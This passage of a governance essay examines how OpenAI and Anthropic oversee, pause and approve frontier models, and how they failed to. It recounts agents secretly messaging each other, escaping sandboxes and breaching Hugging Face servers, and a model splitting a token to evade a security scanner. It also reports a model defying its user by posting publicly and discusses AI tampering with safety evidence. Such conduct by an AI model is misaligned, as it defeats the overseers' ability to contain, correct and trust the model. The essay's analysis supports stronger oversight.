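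OpenAI has good reasons to keep some of this private. Staff may argue more freely if they don't expect their names to be published, and detailed security requirements could help an attacker. But OpenAI could publish which office made each decision, the date and whether SAG agreed, without revealing anything about its defences. Without those details, outsiders can't check whether the most senior approvers took part before the restart or only heard about it afterwards.

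### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In the Astra case, the test results took only days to reach people who could act on them. Before the Hugging Face incident, several groups at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble, but nobody with the authority to stop the work seems to have known about all the signs.

The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI had begun training in May or June and did not plan to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that AI agents that were supposed to work separately were leaving messages for one another, and that some had reached the internet without permission.

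On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responding staff traced the activity to agents using the message board to move through OpenAI's network. The on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. CyberScoop also reports that the run was allowed to continue.

The agents' activity then overloaded an internal service, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance, even though one team had seen it in May and other staff had come across it eight days earlier. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, according to CyberScoop. By 8 July, agents were online again and had set up a new message board.

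OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems over the following days. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that on 16 July Hugging Face disclosed an attack by AI agents, and OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it had been affected. OpenAI received another alert on 19 July and began to stop the evaluations. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to help revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI realised only then that its own models had carried out the attack.

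That was 23 days after the June alert and nearly eight weeks after the first signs. By then, the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and, according to Axios, read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems.

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) highlights gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. This seems a fair reading, because the company detected some of the behaviour but had no way to get that information to someone who could see its significance.

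A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 1% chance at the outset that the company has seriously lost control of its agents, and that each of three warning signs is five times as likely if it has. Someone who sees one sign should raise the chance to about 5%. Someone who sees two should put it at 20%, and someone who sees all three at 56%. If three groups see one sign each, every group can reasonably conclude that there is probably an innocent explanation, when a person with all the evidence would think that there probably isn't. (This assumes that the signs are independent. If two of them have the same cause, the combined chance is lower.)

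The staff who let the June evaluation continue are easy to judge too harshly. They were testing hacking skills, so the model was supposed to do things that look like an attack. They may also have seen many false alarms. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but added that it had the benefit of hindsight.

However, people could see at the time that agents were communicating and reaching the internet in ways that OpenAI had not allowed. Agents in a test of hacking skills are expected to attack the target that the testers provide, but this doesn't justify contact with systems outside the test. A company's rules could let on-call staff decide that an alert inside the test is harmless, but require them to report any outside contact to someone more senior and stop the evaluation until that person replies.

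Resuming in July may have been a bigger mistake than continuing in June. The evaluations had already stopped, so OpenAI could easily have kept them stopped. It repaired the service and closed the routes it knew about, but did not yet understand why its agents had been using them. The fault in the service was an engineering problem, but the agents' behaviour also raised the question of whether OpenAI should be running this model at all.

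A restart should therefore need at least as much approval as a new run. Whoever approves it should see every earlier alert about the model, including those that staff dismissed, along with an explanation of what happened. Under this rule, the file on 7 July would have included the message board. Resuming would have taken longer, but the company would have been much more likely to notice the pattern.

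The crossing was easier to miss because OpenAI's framework tied most of its reviews to deployment, and this model was never going to be released. OpenAI later found in its records that behaviour had also worsened during training, with agents increasingly probing their surroundings and communicating without permission over a run that contributed to the model. Even with good records, a company can set an alarm only on behaviour it is measuring at the time.

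### How quickly can a company stop a run?

By September, OpenAI's monitoring was faster, but its means of stopping a run had not caught up. On 20 September, an agent training on a search task got past its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown system failed. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

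新京报's *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on state television, adds that human reviewers got involved three minutes after the alert. OpenAI's August rule gave staff 30 minutes to clear a top-priority alert or pause the activity. If this alert was top priority, the run continued for about five times as long as the rule allowed. The reviewers may have taken that long to decide, or they may have decided quickly but been unable to stop the run. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) calls the mechanism that failed a "kill switch".

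OpenAI rated the incident as less serious than the one in July but paused training, evaluation and tool use for its latest models. It later said the pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. Condon reports that OpenAI decided to pause hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. The dates may differ because OpenAI stopped some work on the 20th and more on the 25th. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for training runs.

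OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to have to pause again. The company deserves credit for stopping twice in three months, since each pause delayed expensive work. But outsiders can't check a condition that depends on the company's confidence. They would learn much more from a stated test, such as a month of simulated escapes in which the system stopped every run within a minute.

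In November OpenAI described Control Room, its central system for tracking and stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the model's output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. 凤凰网 reports that each job needs permission every time the model is to produce more output. When someone orders a stop, the system marks the job as cancelled and refuses its next request. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because a store of recent permissions takes time to update, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it.

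The system also stops output if Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it. Engineers call this failing closed. An agent that disabled Control Room would therefore stop itself and every other job that depends on it. This is clearly better than a shutdown mechanism whose failure leaves the run going, at least for the jobs Control Room covers. By November these included all research jobs on frontier models.

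AI monitors check the model's reasoning and actions. Depending on how serious a problem looks, they can either raise an alert or pause the job without a person's order. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job also stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Such a rule would have covered what happened on 20 September, provided that it worked.

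For less clear-cut problems, people still have to decide. Under OpenAI's August rule, top-priority alerts go to the safety, security and research teams together, and "those teams" should pause the activity if they can't clear it in time. The rule did not specify whether one team could stop a run if the other two disagreed. Letting any one team do so would be safer, since a mistaken pause usually delays the run by a few hours and the other teams can argue for a restart.

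If an incident like September's happened again under the August rule, but with Control Room working, the alert would come after 15 minutes, staff would have up to 30 minutes to decide, and the run would stop within 35 seconds. The whole process could take about 46 minutes. Making the stop itself instant would save only about 1% of that time. To respond much faster, OpenAI would have to detect problems sooner, give staff less time to decide, or let the monitors pause more jobs without waiting for staff.

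The rule also has to cover alerts that nobody answers, because the August wording depends on somebody being there to investigate. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, so whoever wants the run to continue has to act.

Suppose staff fail to answer 5% of high-priority alerts in time, and one alert in 50 is real. If runs continue by default, one alert in 1,000 will be a real problem that nobody stops. If they pause by default, 49 alerts in 1,000 will cause an unnecessary pause. The automatic pause is therefore worthwhile if a missed problem does more than 49 times as much harm as an unnecessary pause. That condition seems easy to meet when the model can break into other companies' servers.

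Frequent false alarms could still undermine the arrangement. Staff who lose work to an automatic pause every week will want a higher trigger, or will acknowledge alerts without reading them to keep their runs going. An acknowledgement should therefore delay the pause only briefly, unless a named person has recorded a reason to continue.

### When the approved system changes

While developing the 737 MAX airliner, Boeing made its MCAS software more powerful without a new safety review to match. MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. Boeing first designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres and limited each movement to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests had shown handling problems at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to cover them and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

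The new version could also act without the high g-force reading that the first had required as a second signal, so a single faulty sensor could set it off. Boeing reviewed parts of the design again but did not redo the full safety assessment for the more powerful system. Some flight-test staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, knew about the change, but key engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft and the officials who approved the training for its pilots did not.

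Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false reading from one sensor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a fault and correct it within seconds. A safety review of the enlarged system might have accepted the same assumption, and so might not have prevented the crashes. But the people best placed to question the assumption were working from an outdated description of what MCAS could do.

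Boeing's engineers chose to enlarge MCAS and knew by how much, so they could have asked for a new review before making the change. An AI developer may not have that chance, because a model can gain an ability in training that no one chose to give it, and the developer may find out only at the next test. The developer therefore can't rely on staff to report each change as they make it.

The board can attach limits to its original approval. It might approve a run only up to a test score of 91, with a named set of tools and no internet access. If the model scores higher or gets online, the approval lapses and the run pauses until the board renews the approval. The research team doesn't have to decide whether a change is important enough to report, because the board has already decided which changes end the approval. Under such a rule, one of OpenAI's training runs would have lost its approval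 in late May, when an agent first reached the internet without permission.

The people who answer alerts need checking as well. Boeing relied on pilots to react within seconds to a fault that many had never heard of, because their manuals did not describe MCAS. An AI company that relies on staff to judge an alert within 30 minutes can test them by sending realistic false alerts at night and at weekends and recording how long someone takes to stop the run.

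## Who approves using a new model to build the next one

When a company finishes training a model, its own researchers are usually the first to use it. They may have it write code, design experiments and look for faults in training runs, which helps them build the next model sooner. Letting staff use a model is therefore a decision about capability, even though the model doesn't change.

Whoever approves using a new model to build the next one also sets how much time later approvers will have, perhaps without noticing. Imagine a company whose next model would take six months to build, and whose safety staff need five months to prepare tests and safeguards for it. If the researchers adopt a new model that makes their work 50% faster, the next one will take four months and the safeguards will be a month late, even though the board never voted for a shorter deadline. If the next model makes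 work another 50% faster, its successor will take about 2.7 months.

The safety staff can use the new model too. If they also work 50% faster, they need only about 3.3 months and finish in time. But some safety work consists of watching a model's behavior for weeks, or waiting for outside experts and directors to read things, and AI may not speed this up as much as it speeds up programming.

Some of this acceleration has already happened. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that AI was speeding up parts of the research behind the company's next models, and that agents could do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. Lehane distinguished this from fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build one generation after another by themselves, and which was not happening. But METR's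 estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled suggests that deadlines can shrink long before that point.

### Why release rules miss it

A rule that applies at release comes too late for this decision. If staff use a model for three months before anyone asks to release it, the approver can still refuse, but the company keeps the results of three months of faster research. Some models, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, never come up for release.

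OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies its risk processes to models that the company has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", but the internal cases concern only risks from circumventing oversight. The processes would not cover internal use of a model that obeyed its overseers perfectly and doubled the speed of research. The Preparedness Framework fills part of this gap with its thresholds for AI self-improvement, but only the Critical threshold, which is very high, calls for safeguards whether or not OpenAI plans a release.

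Anthropic's risk reports cover every public model but only some internal ones. Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic must include an internal model if it determines that the model could pose risks from automated research or from high-stakes misalignment (pursuing the wrong goals where it could do great damage), and that these risks significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any model the company uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". A model that made every researcher twice as fast, with people still directing the work, would not meet that minimum, although Anthropic could decide to include it.

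The policy also requires a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those Anthropic has already analysed in public. The 30 days run from the finding, which may come well after staff start using the model. If staff started using it on 1 January and Anthropic made the finding on 1 March, an analysis published on 31 March would be on time.

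If Anthropic deploys a model internally between reports, it must explain in the next report how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. People who know they will have to explain themselves may take more care. But the review itself can only help with later decisions, because by then the model has already sped up the research.

One change to the policy makes small steps harder to miss. Version 3.0, from February 2026, compared internal models with Anthropic's public ones, so each new release could raise the level that an internal model had to exceed. The July version compares them with models already covered by a risk report.

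### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the best-documented case of a company withdrawing a model from its own staff. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave some staff limited, monitored access, and they saw the model misbehave in ways that the company's earlier tests had not caught.

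In one case, the model found a better training method while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post the results only on the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then submitted the method publicly. Earlier models had given up at that point.

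OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest. The discovery was small, but AI research by an unreleased model had helped a rival's model, and nobody at OpenAI had approved publishing that research.

In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because the model's code contained a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the whole token never appeared in the code the scanner checked. A reviewer who looked at each action separately might have approved all of them.

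OpenAI paused internal deployment. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. Before restoring limited access, it replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

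That judgement is open to question. In one of the missed cases, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' machines. In another, it tried to kill every process it could on the machine it was using, and failed only because the command timed out. An approver should ask what would have happened if the command had worked.

The case is still a good argument for letting a few people use a model under close watch before many do, since testing alone had missed these problems. It is weaker evidence that the replacement safeguards were good enough. OpenAI based the new tests on failures it had already seen, and the next model may fail differently. Another weakness is that the user, who wants the work finished, decides whether the monitor paused a session over a false alarm. If the alert concerns an escape from the sandbox, somebody else should decide.

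OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it realised that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In it, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. This could well be true of the long-running model, since the break-in happened during an evaluation and mainly involved what was apparently a different model. But a check between research and staff use does nothing to stop a model from escaping before that check takes place.

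OpenAI made an alignment evaluation compulsory for Astra, but its descriptions differ slightly on when the evaluation has to happen. The company's safety overview puts it before any internal use, while Lehane puts it before "broader internal deployment", which would let a small group start earlier. Either could be sensible, but a rule should specify how many people can use the model before the evaluation and what they can do with it. By November, OpenAI also required a review when a model moved from research to staff use.

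A model could pass an alignment evaluation and still halve the time until the next model, so the review should also include a forecast of how much the model will speed up research, and a statement from the safety teams on whether they can keep up. If they can't, the company could let staff use the model only for safety work at first, and allow capabilities research later.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

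On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two measures that directly address timing. The first was a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next model. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start from November to January and will delay it further if it isn't satisfied with progress on safety by then. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main purpose was to gain time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay.

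Anthropic made this decision before the run began, when it was still easy to stop. OpenAI had far fewer options when it found that Astra might be Critical. But Amodei's announcement, as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), refers only to "a higher standard of alignment and security". It doesn't define the standard or name the person who will decide in January whether Anthropic has met it.

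The second measure is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei also wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which models how AI development might unfold, estimated the effect of these measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the group's model if Anthropic maintains it throughout takeoff, the period when AI rapidly accelerates its own development. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's latest takeoff model to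 estimate how much waiting would delay superintelligence.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI can automate nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |

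The first estimate is so low because it assumes the rest of Anthropic's research continues, with staff still improving RL, tools and training data while the pretraining run waits. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

The assumption may also be too strong. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. If so, its combined measures will slow it down more than the pretraining delay alone. Another commenter asks whether the delay is real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be about to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. A third replies that somebody would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause.

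Amodei, whose essay came out the day before Lifland's estimate, makes a different case for the delay, calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap were three months, six weeks would be almost half of it. But if the delay sets Anthropic's abilities back by only two or three days, it can't also erase half of the company's technical lead. The two views fit together better if Amodei is thinking of products. Customers might get the next model six weeks late, which could cost Anthropic a lot of sales, while its research barely slowed.

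Whether the delay makes the next model safer depends on what the security and alignment teams achieve in the six weeks, not on the figure of two or three days. If they make the weights much harder to steal, the delay is worthwhile even if it postpones nothing else. But it seems to give society very little extra time to prepare.

The 14-day wait is closer to a real gate on internal deployment, but research continues during it with the previous model. Suppose the old model makes research 1.5 times as fast as people working alone, and the new one makes it twice as fast. In 14 days, the company does 21 days' worth of unaided research with the old model, instead of 28 with the new one. Once it switches, it can make up the difference in 3.5 days, so the wait delays research by that much. If the new model made research six times as fast, the delay would be 10.5 days. The wait therefore has the most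 effect after a big jump in capability, when approvers most need the time.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits would total 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because of the work done with older models. Lifland calls the wait "non-negligible" and good practice for longer ones, but would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

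A waiting period needs a clear start. Companies often keep training a model after they begin using it, so it can be hard to tell when training ended. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a stricter version for legislators. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights, and could use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. The rule would apply once a model was substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so a company couldn't avoid it by making many small improvements.

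The proposal lets training continue during the wait. If it didn't, developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Anthropic's version has no auditor, and the company judges for itself which models advance the frontier and which research aims to improve capabilities. The aim of research could be hard to judge, because a tool that runs experiments faster is useful for both safety and capabilities research.

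A wait is also different from an approval. If nobody has to read the test results, staff can start using the model on the fifteenth day whatever the results were. Anthropic could fix this by keeping the restriction in place until a named person signs off.

### When the model helps to write the evidence

The person who approves the new model's use will increasingly rely on tests and reports that AI helped to produce. A model can mislead that person without bad intentions. It might write a grader that is too lenient, or leave an odd result out of a summary because it looked like noise.

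For models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, Anthropic's policy recommends that analyses of threats from AI meet "very high evidentiary standards" and examine carefully whether AI systems could have manipulated the evidence. This is one of the policy's industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. But Anthropic declared on 10 November that the threshold for this recommendation had been met, so by the company's own account the recommendation now applies.

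Anthropic separately plans to keep records of all its own critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It is hard to see an alternative, since nobody could read all those records, but an approver who relies on the search is again relying on AI.

Checking a random sample of a model's work will usually reveal widespread carelessness but can easily miss deliberate, well-aimed sabotage. A person might have time to check only 50 of the 1,000 files of test code and analysis that a model wrote. If 100 of the files contain errors, a random sample of 50 has a better than 99% chance of including at least one of them. If a single altered file hides the dangerous result, the chance of picking it is 5%. The person would do better to start from the report's main conclusion and work back to the few files it depends on.

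Staff could also have an older model check the new one's work. It might miss more, but people have had longer to learn its weaknesses, and it is less likely to share the new model's faults if the company trained it differently. Staff can measure how well it checks by planting errors. If it finds 36 out of 40, it catches about 90% of errors of the kinds people thought to plant. It may do worse on a trick like the split login token, which nobody at OpenAI seems to have expected. In that case the model described what it was doing in its comments and reasoning, so a person who read them would have understood, but approvers can't count on later models doing the same.

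The standard calls for a careful analysis of whether the evidence is suspect, which a human approver can do even though no one could check everything. The approver can ask for a list of the evidence that came from a model and the evidence that people reproduced themselves, and ask whether the conclusion would still hold without the model's part. If it would, the approver doesn't have to trust the model. Otherwise, they can give a narrower permission based on evidence people have checked, such as letting 20 researchers use the model in a sandbox that human testers have failed to break.

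Using the new model for research leaves less time for this checking before the next decision. A company could therefore delay internal deployment until the checks are complete and the 14 days have passed. If it required only the wait, the 14 days could pass before anyone had reproduced a single result. The wait is still useful because managers in a hurry could otherwise declare the checks complete after two days.

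## What a board can stop

A board of directors oversees the executives who decide how a company may use a new model. At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives can approve most steps without asking the board first. The board can stop one of those steps only if it has the power to do so and hears about the step in time.

A board can have four kinds of power over a decision. Executives may have to tell the board about it, consult the board before making it, or get the board's approval before acting on it. The board may also be able to reverse the decision afterwards. Companies often call all of these "oversight", so the word alone doesn't make clear which power a board has.

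A right to be told stops nothing by itself, but directors can't use their other powers without it. A right to be consulted is a little stronger, because executives who ignore a written objection will have to explain themselves if the step goes wrong. Approval and reversal both give the board the last word. But when directors are slow, divided or badly informed, the company has to wait if it needs their approval, whereas it can go ahead if they only have the power to reverse its decision.

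A power of reversal is also worth little when nobody can undo the step.

| Step | What a board could still undo | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights | Almost nothing | Copies that other people have made |
| Releasing a model on the company's own servers | Customers' access | Attacks that someone has already carried out with it |
| Letting staff use a model for research | Staff access | What the staff have learned, and their head start on the next model |
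| Training a model | Further training, and the company's copy of the weights | The spending, and any copy that a thief has taken |

Suppose a release on the company's own servers causes all its harm at a steady rate over 12 weeks, and the board meets every eight weeks. On average, the board will meet four weeks after the release, when a third of the harm has already happened. If the company has published the weights, the board can't prevent the rest either, because other people already have copies.

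To use any of these powers, directors need the facts while there is still a choice to make, staff who can check what the executives tell them, and some protection from being removed by the people they might refuse. They also need a workable alternative to saying yes. Suppose a full release would bring benefits of 100 and expected harm of 70, while a release to a few hundred vetted users would bring benefits of 60 and expected harm of 15. If the executives ask only about the full release, the board should approve it, because a net gain of 30 is better than nothing. But the limited release would have gained 45, so the executives made part of the decision when they chose which options to present.

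### The test in India and the November crisis

OpenAI and Microsoft, its biggest investor, once had a joint safety board that was supposed to review releases of their most capable models. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had done this without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had included an early version and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

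OpenAI's directors seem to have learned of the missing approval by accident. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and brought it up. Neither the chief executive, Sam Altman, nor the president, Greg Brockman, had mentioned it during the meeting.

The test was small and apparently did little harm. But a right of approval is useless if people can go ahead without asking. A company could prevent this by having the software that runs its models block a new model until its approval is recorded, much as OpenAI's Control Room now blocks output to a cancelled job.

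A year later, on 17 November 2023, the directors used their most drastic power and dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. One of them, Helen Toner, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within a week, and three of the four directors who voted for the dismissal lost their seats.

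The crisis does not prove that OpenAI's board could never stop anything, though people often cite it as proof. The directors were not refusing a particular model, and the law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded in 2024 that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. The directors also explained themselves very poorly, which must have lost them support among the staff. If they had only delayed a release by a month, the employees might well have grumbled and accepted it.

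Nobody disputed the directors' legal power to dismiss Altman, but it did them little good because they had no plan that employees and investors would accept. Those groups could do more damage to the company by leaving than the board could prevent by staying firm. A board that can only dismiss the chief executive will probably tolerate a lot before using that power. Smaller powers, such as holding one release, are more useful because directors can exercise them without risking the whole company.

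### From reversing decisions to halting releases

In December 2023, a month after Altman's return, the trial version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework left decisions to the company's leadership but let the board reverse them. In May 2024 the board formed a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman, the chief executive, was one of its first four members, so he sat on the committee that advised the board on his own safety decisions.

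Altman left the committee that September (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and OpenAI said the committee could now help delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The April 2025 framework was vaguer. It let the committee review decisions and demand reports, but gave the power to reverse decisions to the full board, where Altman still had a vote.

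The committee's position changed again when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit, and the nonprofit that had controlled the business kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and obtained commitments before letting it proceed. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records California's commitments. Delaware's accompany the "Statement of No Objection" announced in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

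Not For Private Gain (2026) went through both sets of commitments. The main ones for approving models are these:

- The SSC is a committee of the nonprofit's board and oversees safety and security in both the development and the deployment of models.
- It has a contractual right of approval over the company's actions relating to safety and security.
- It can require measures to reduce risk, including a halt to a model's release.
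- Its chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but may observe the company's board meetings.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.

On paper, this is much stronger than the power to reverse a decision. It also avoids the circularity in many approval schemes, because under these commitments the committee's power does not depend on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The SSC can halt a release even if the company has classified the model as harmless.

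The scope of the power is much less clear. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions count as "relating to safety and security". A decision to let researchers use a model that doubles their speed might count, or the company might call it a research matter. The committee oversees development, but the agreements mention halting only in connection with releases, so the company could argue that the committee cannot halt a training run. OpenAI could settle most of these questions by publishing a page or two of the contract.

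It is also unclear whether every major release needs the SSC's approval or can go ahead unless the SSC blocks it. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a reprint of a TechCrunch article, reports that the SSC has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models, which could describe either arrangement.

### How independent is the committee?

The best evidence of the committee at work is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Besides the two delays that the committee formally requested, Kolter described other occasions when its requests for more data before its "final review" held up a model. That suggests the committee normally reviews models before their release. Kolter also testified that the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

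The lack of pushback may mean that OpenAI's executives take the committee seriously, or that the delays were short or fell when the product wasn't ready anyway. Not For Private Gain notes that Kolter's account leaves out when and why the committee stepped in. One case where the company badly wanted to launch and waited a month because the committee insisted would be more informative than ten delays that barely affected its plans.

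Almost everyone on the nonprofit's board also sits on the board of the company it controls. Delaware gave the nonprofit a year to have at least two directors who are not on the company's board, including the SSC's chair, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. For most of that year, Kolter was the only one. On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, announced a second, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment research at OpenAI. Christiano also joined the SSC and can observe the company's board meetings without voting.

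*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard from October 2026, calls this the bare minimum because nine of the eleven directors still serve on both boards. If a dispute over a release reached the full nonprofit board, the two directors who are not on the company's board would need votes from four of the other nine for a majority. Several of those nine have business ties to OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs an OpenAI partner company, and the two directors appointed in July 2026 run companies that are substantial customers.

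Overlap between the two boards lets the nonprofit's directors hear about the company's plans early, whereas a completely separate board might get only a polished presentation twice a year. Directors can also have separate legal duties in each role, and the agreements require annual training on how to handle both. But if nine people have just agreed as company directors that a launch is important, they are unlikely to become much more sceptical when they meet as the nonprofit's board. A better compromise would be to keep some overlap on the full board and give the SSC a majority of members who have no seat on the company's board.

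The SSC is also weakly protected from removal. The nonprofit's board defined the committee's authority in a document that OpenAI has not published, and the board could presumably redefine that authority or choose different members. The Delaware Department of Justice gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, so OpenAI could not easily dismantle the committee in secret, but replacing one awkward member might not count as a significant change.

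OpenAI has answered doubts about the committee's independence partly by pointing to its new member, Christiano. Taylor said that Christiano's experience and technical judgement would strengthen the board's oversight, and the Foundation wrote that its governance is stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Christiano fits that description. On the day of the appointment, Christiano published *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), which said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A company that wanted a compliant member would have been foolish to choose someone who would publish that, but one member can still be outvoted.

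### Who does the committee's reading?

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the nonprofit had hired people to give away money. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. Taylor was asked in court whether it employed anyone for AI safety research, and answered that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization".

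Taylor was answering a question about research, so it would be unfair to read this as denying that the nonprofit has any part in oversight. The agreements also let the committee borrow staff from the company. But a borrowed employee who advises against a launch has to return to a manager who wanted it.

Staff could make a big difference to the committee at little cost to OpenAI. Five directors who each gave the committee three hours a week would provide 750 hours a year. Two full-time analysts would add about 3,500, which they could spend reading raw test results, talking to the people who ran the tests and finding out who had disagreed.

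Outsiders can't tell how the committee handled the events of summer 2026, which would have been a good test of its powers. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the SSC about the agents' secret message board before the Hugging Face break-in, or whether the committee approved the restart of training and the release of Astra. It did say that the SSC would oversee its investigation of the break-in. OpenAI did not reply when TechCrunch asked for Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety after the incidents, and Kolter had not commented publicly as of early September, according to Ammon News.

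The right fix depends on whether the committee knew about the early warnings. If nobody told it, OpenAI should change what staff have to report, perhaps by having them tell the chair within a day whenever an agent reaches an outside system. If the committee knew and let the tests continue, more reports won't help, and OpenAI needs different members or better advisers. A power to halt releases was no use in either case, because the company never planned to release the model mainly responsible.

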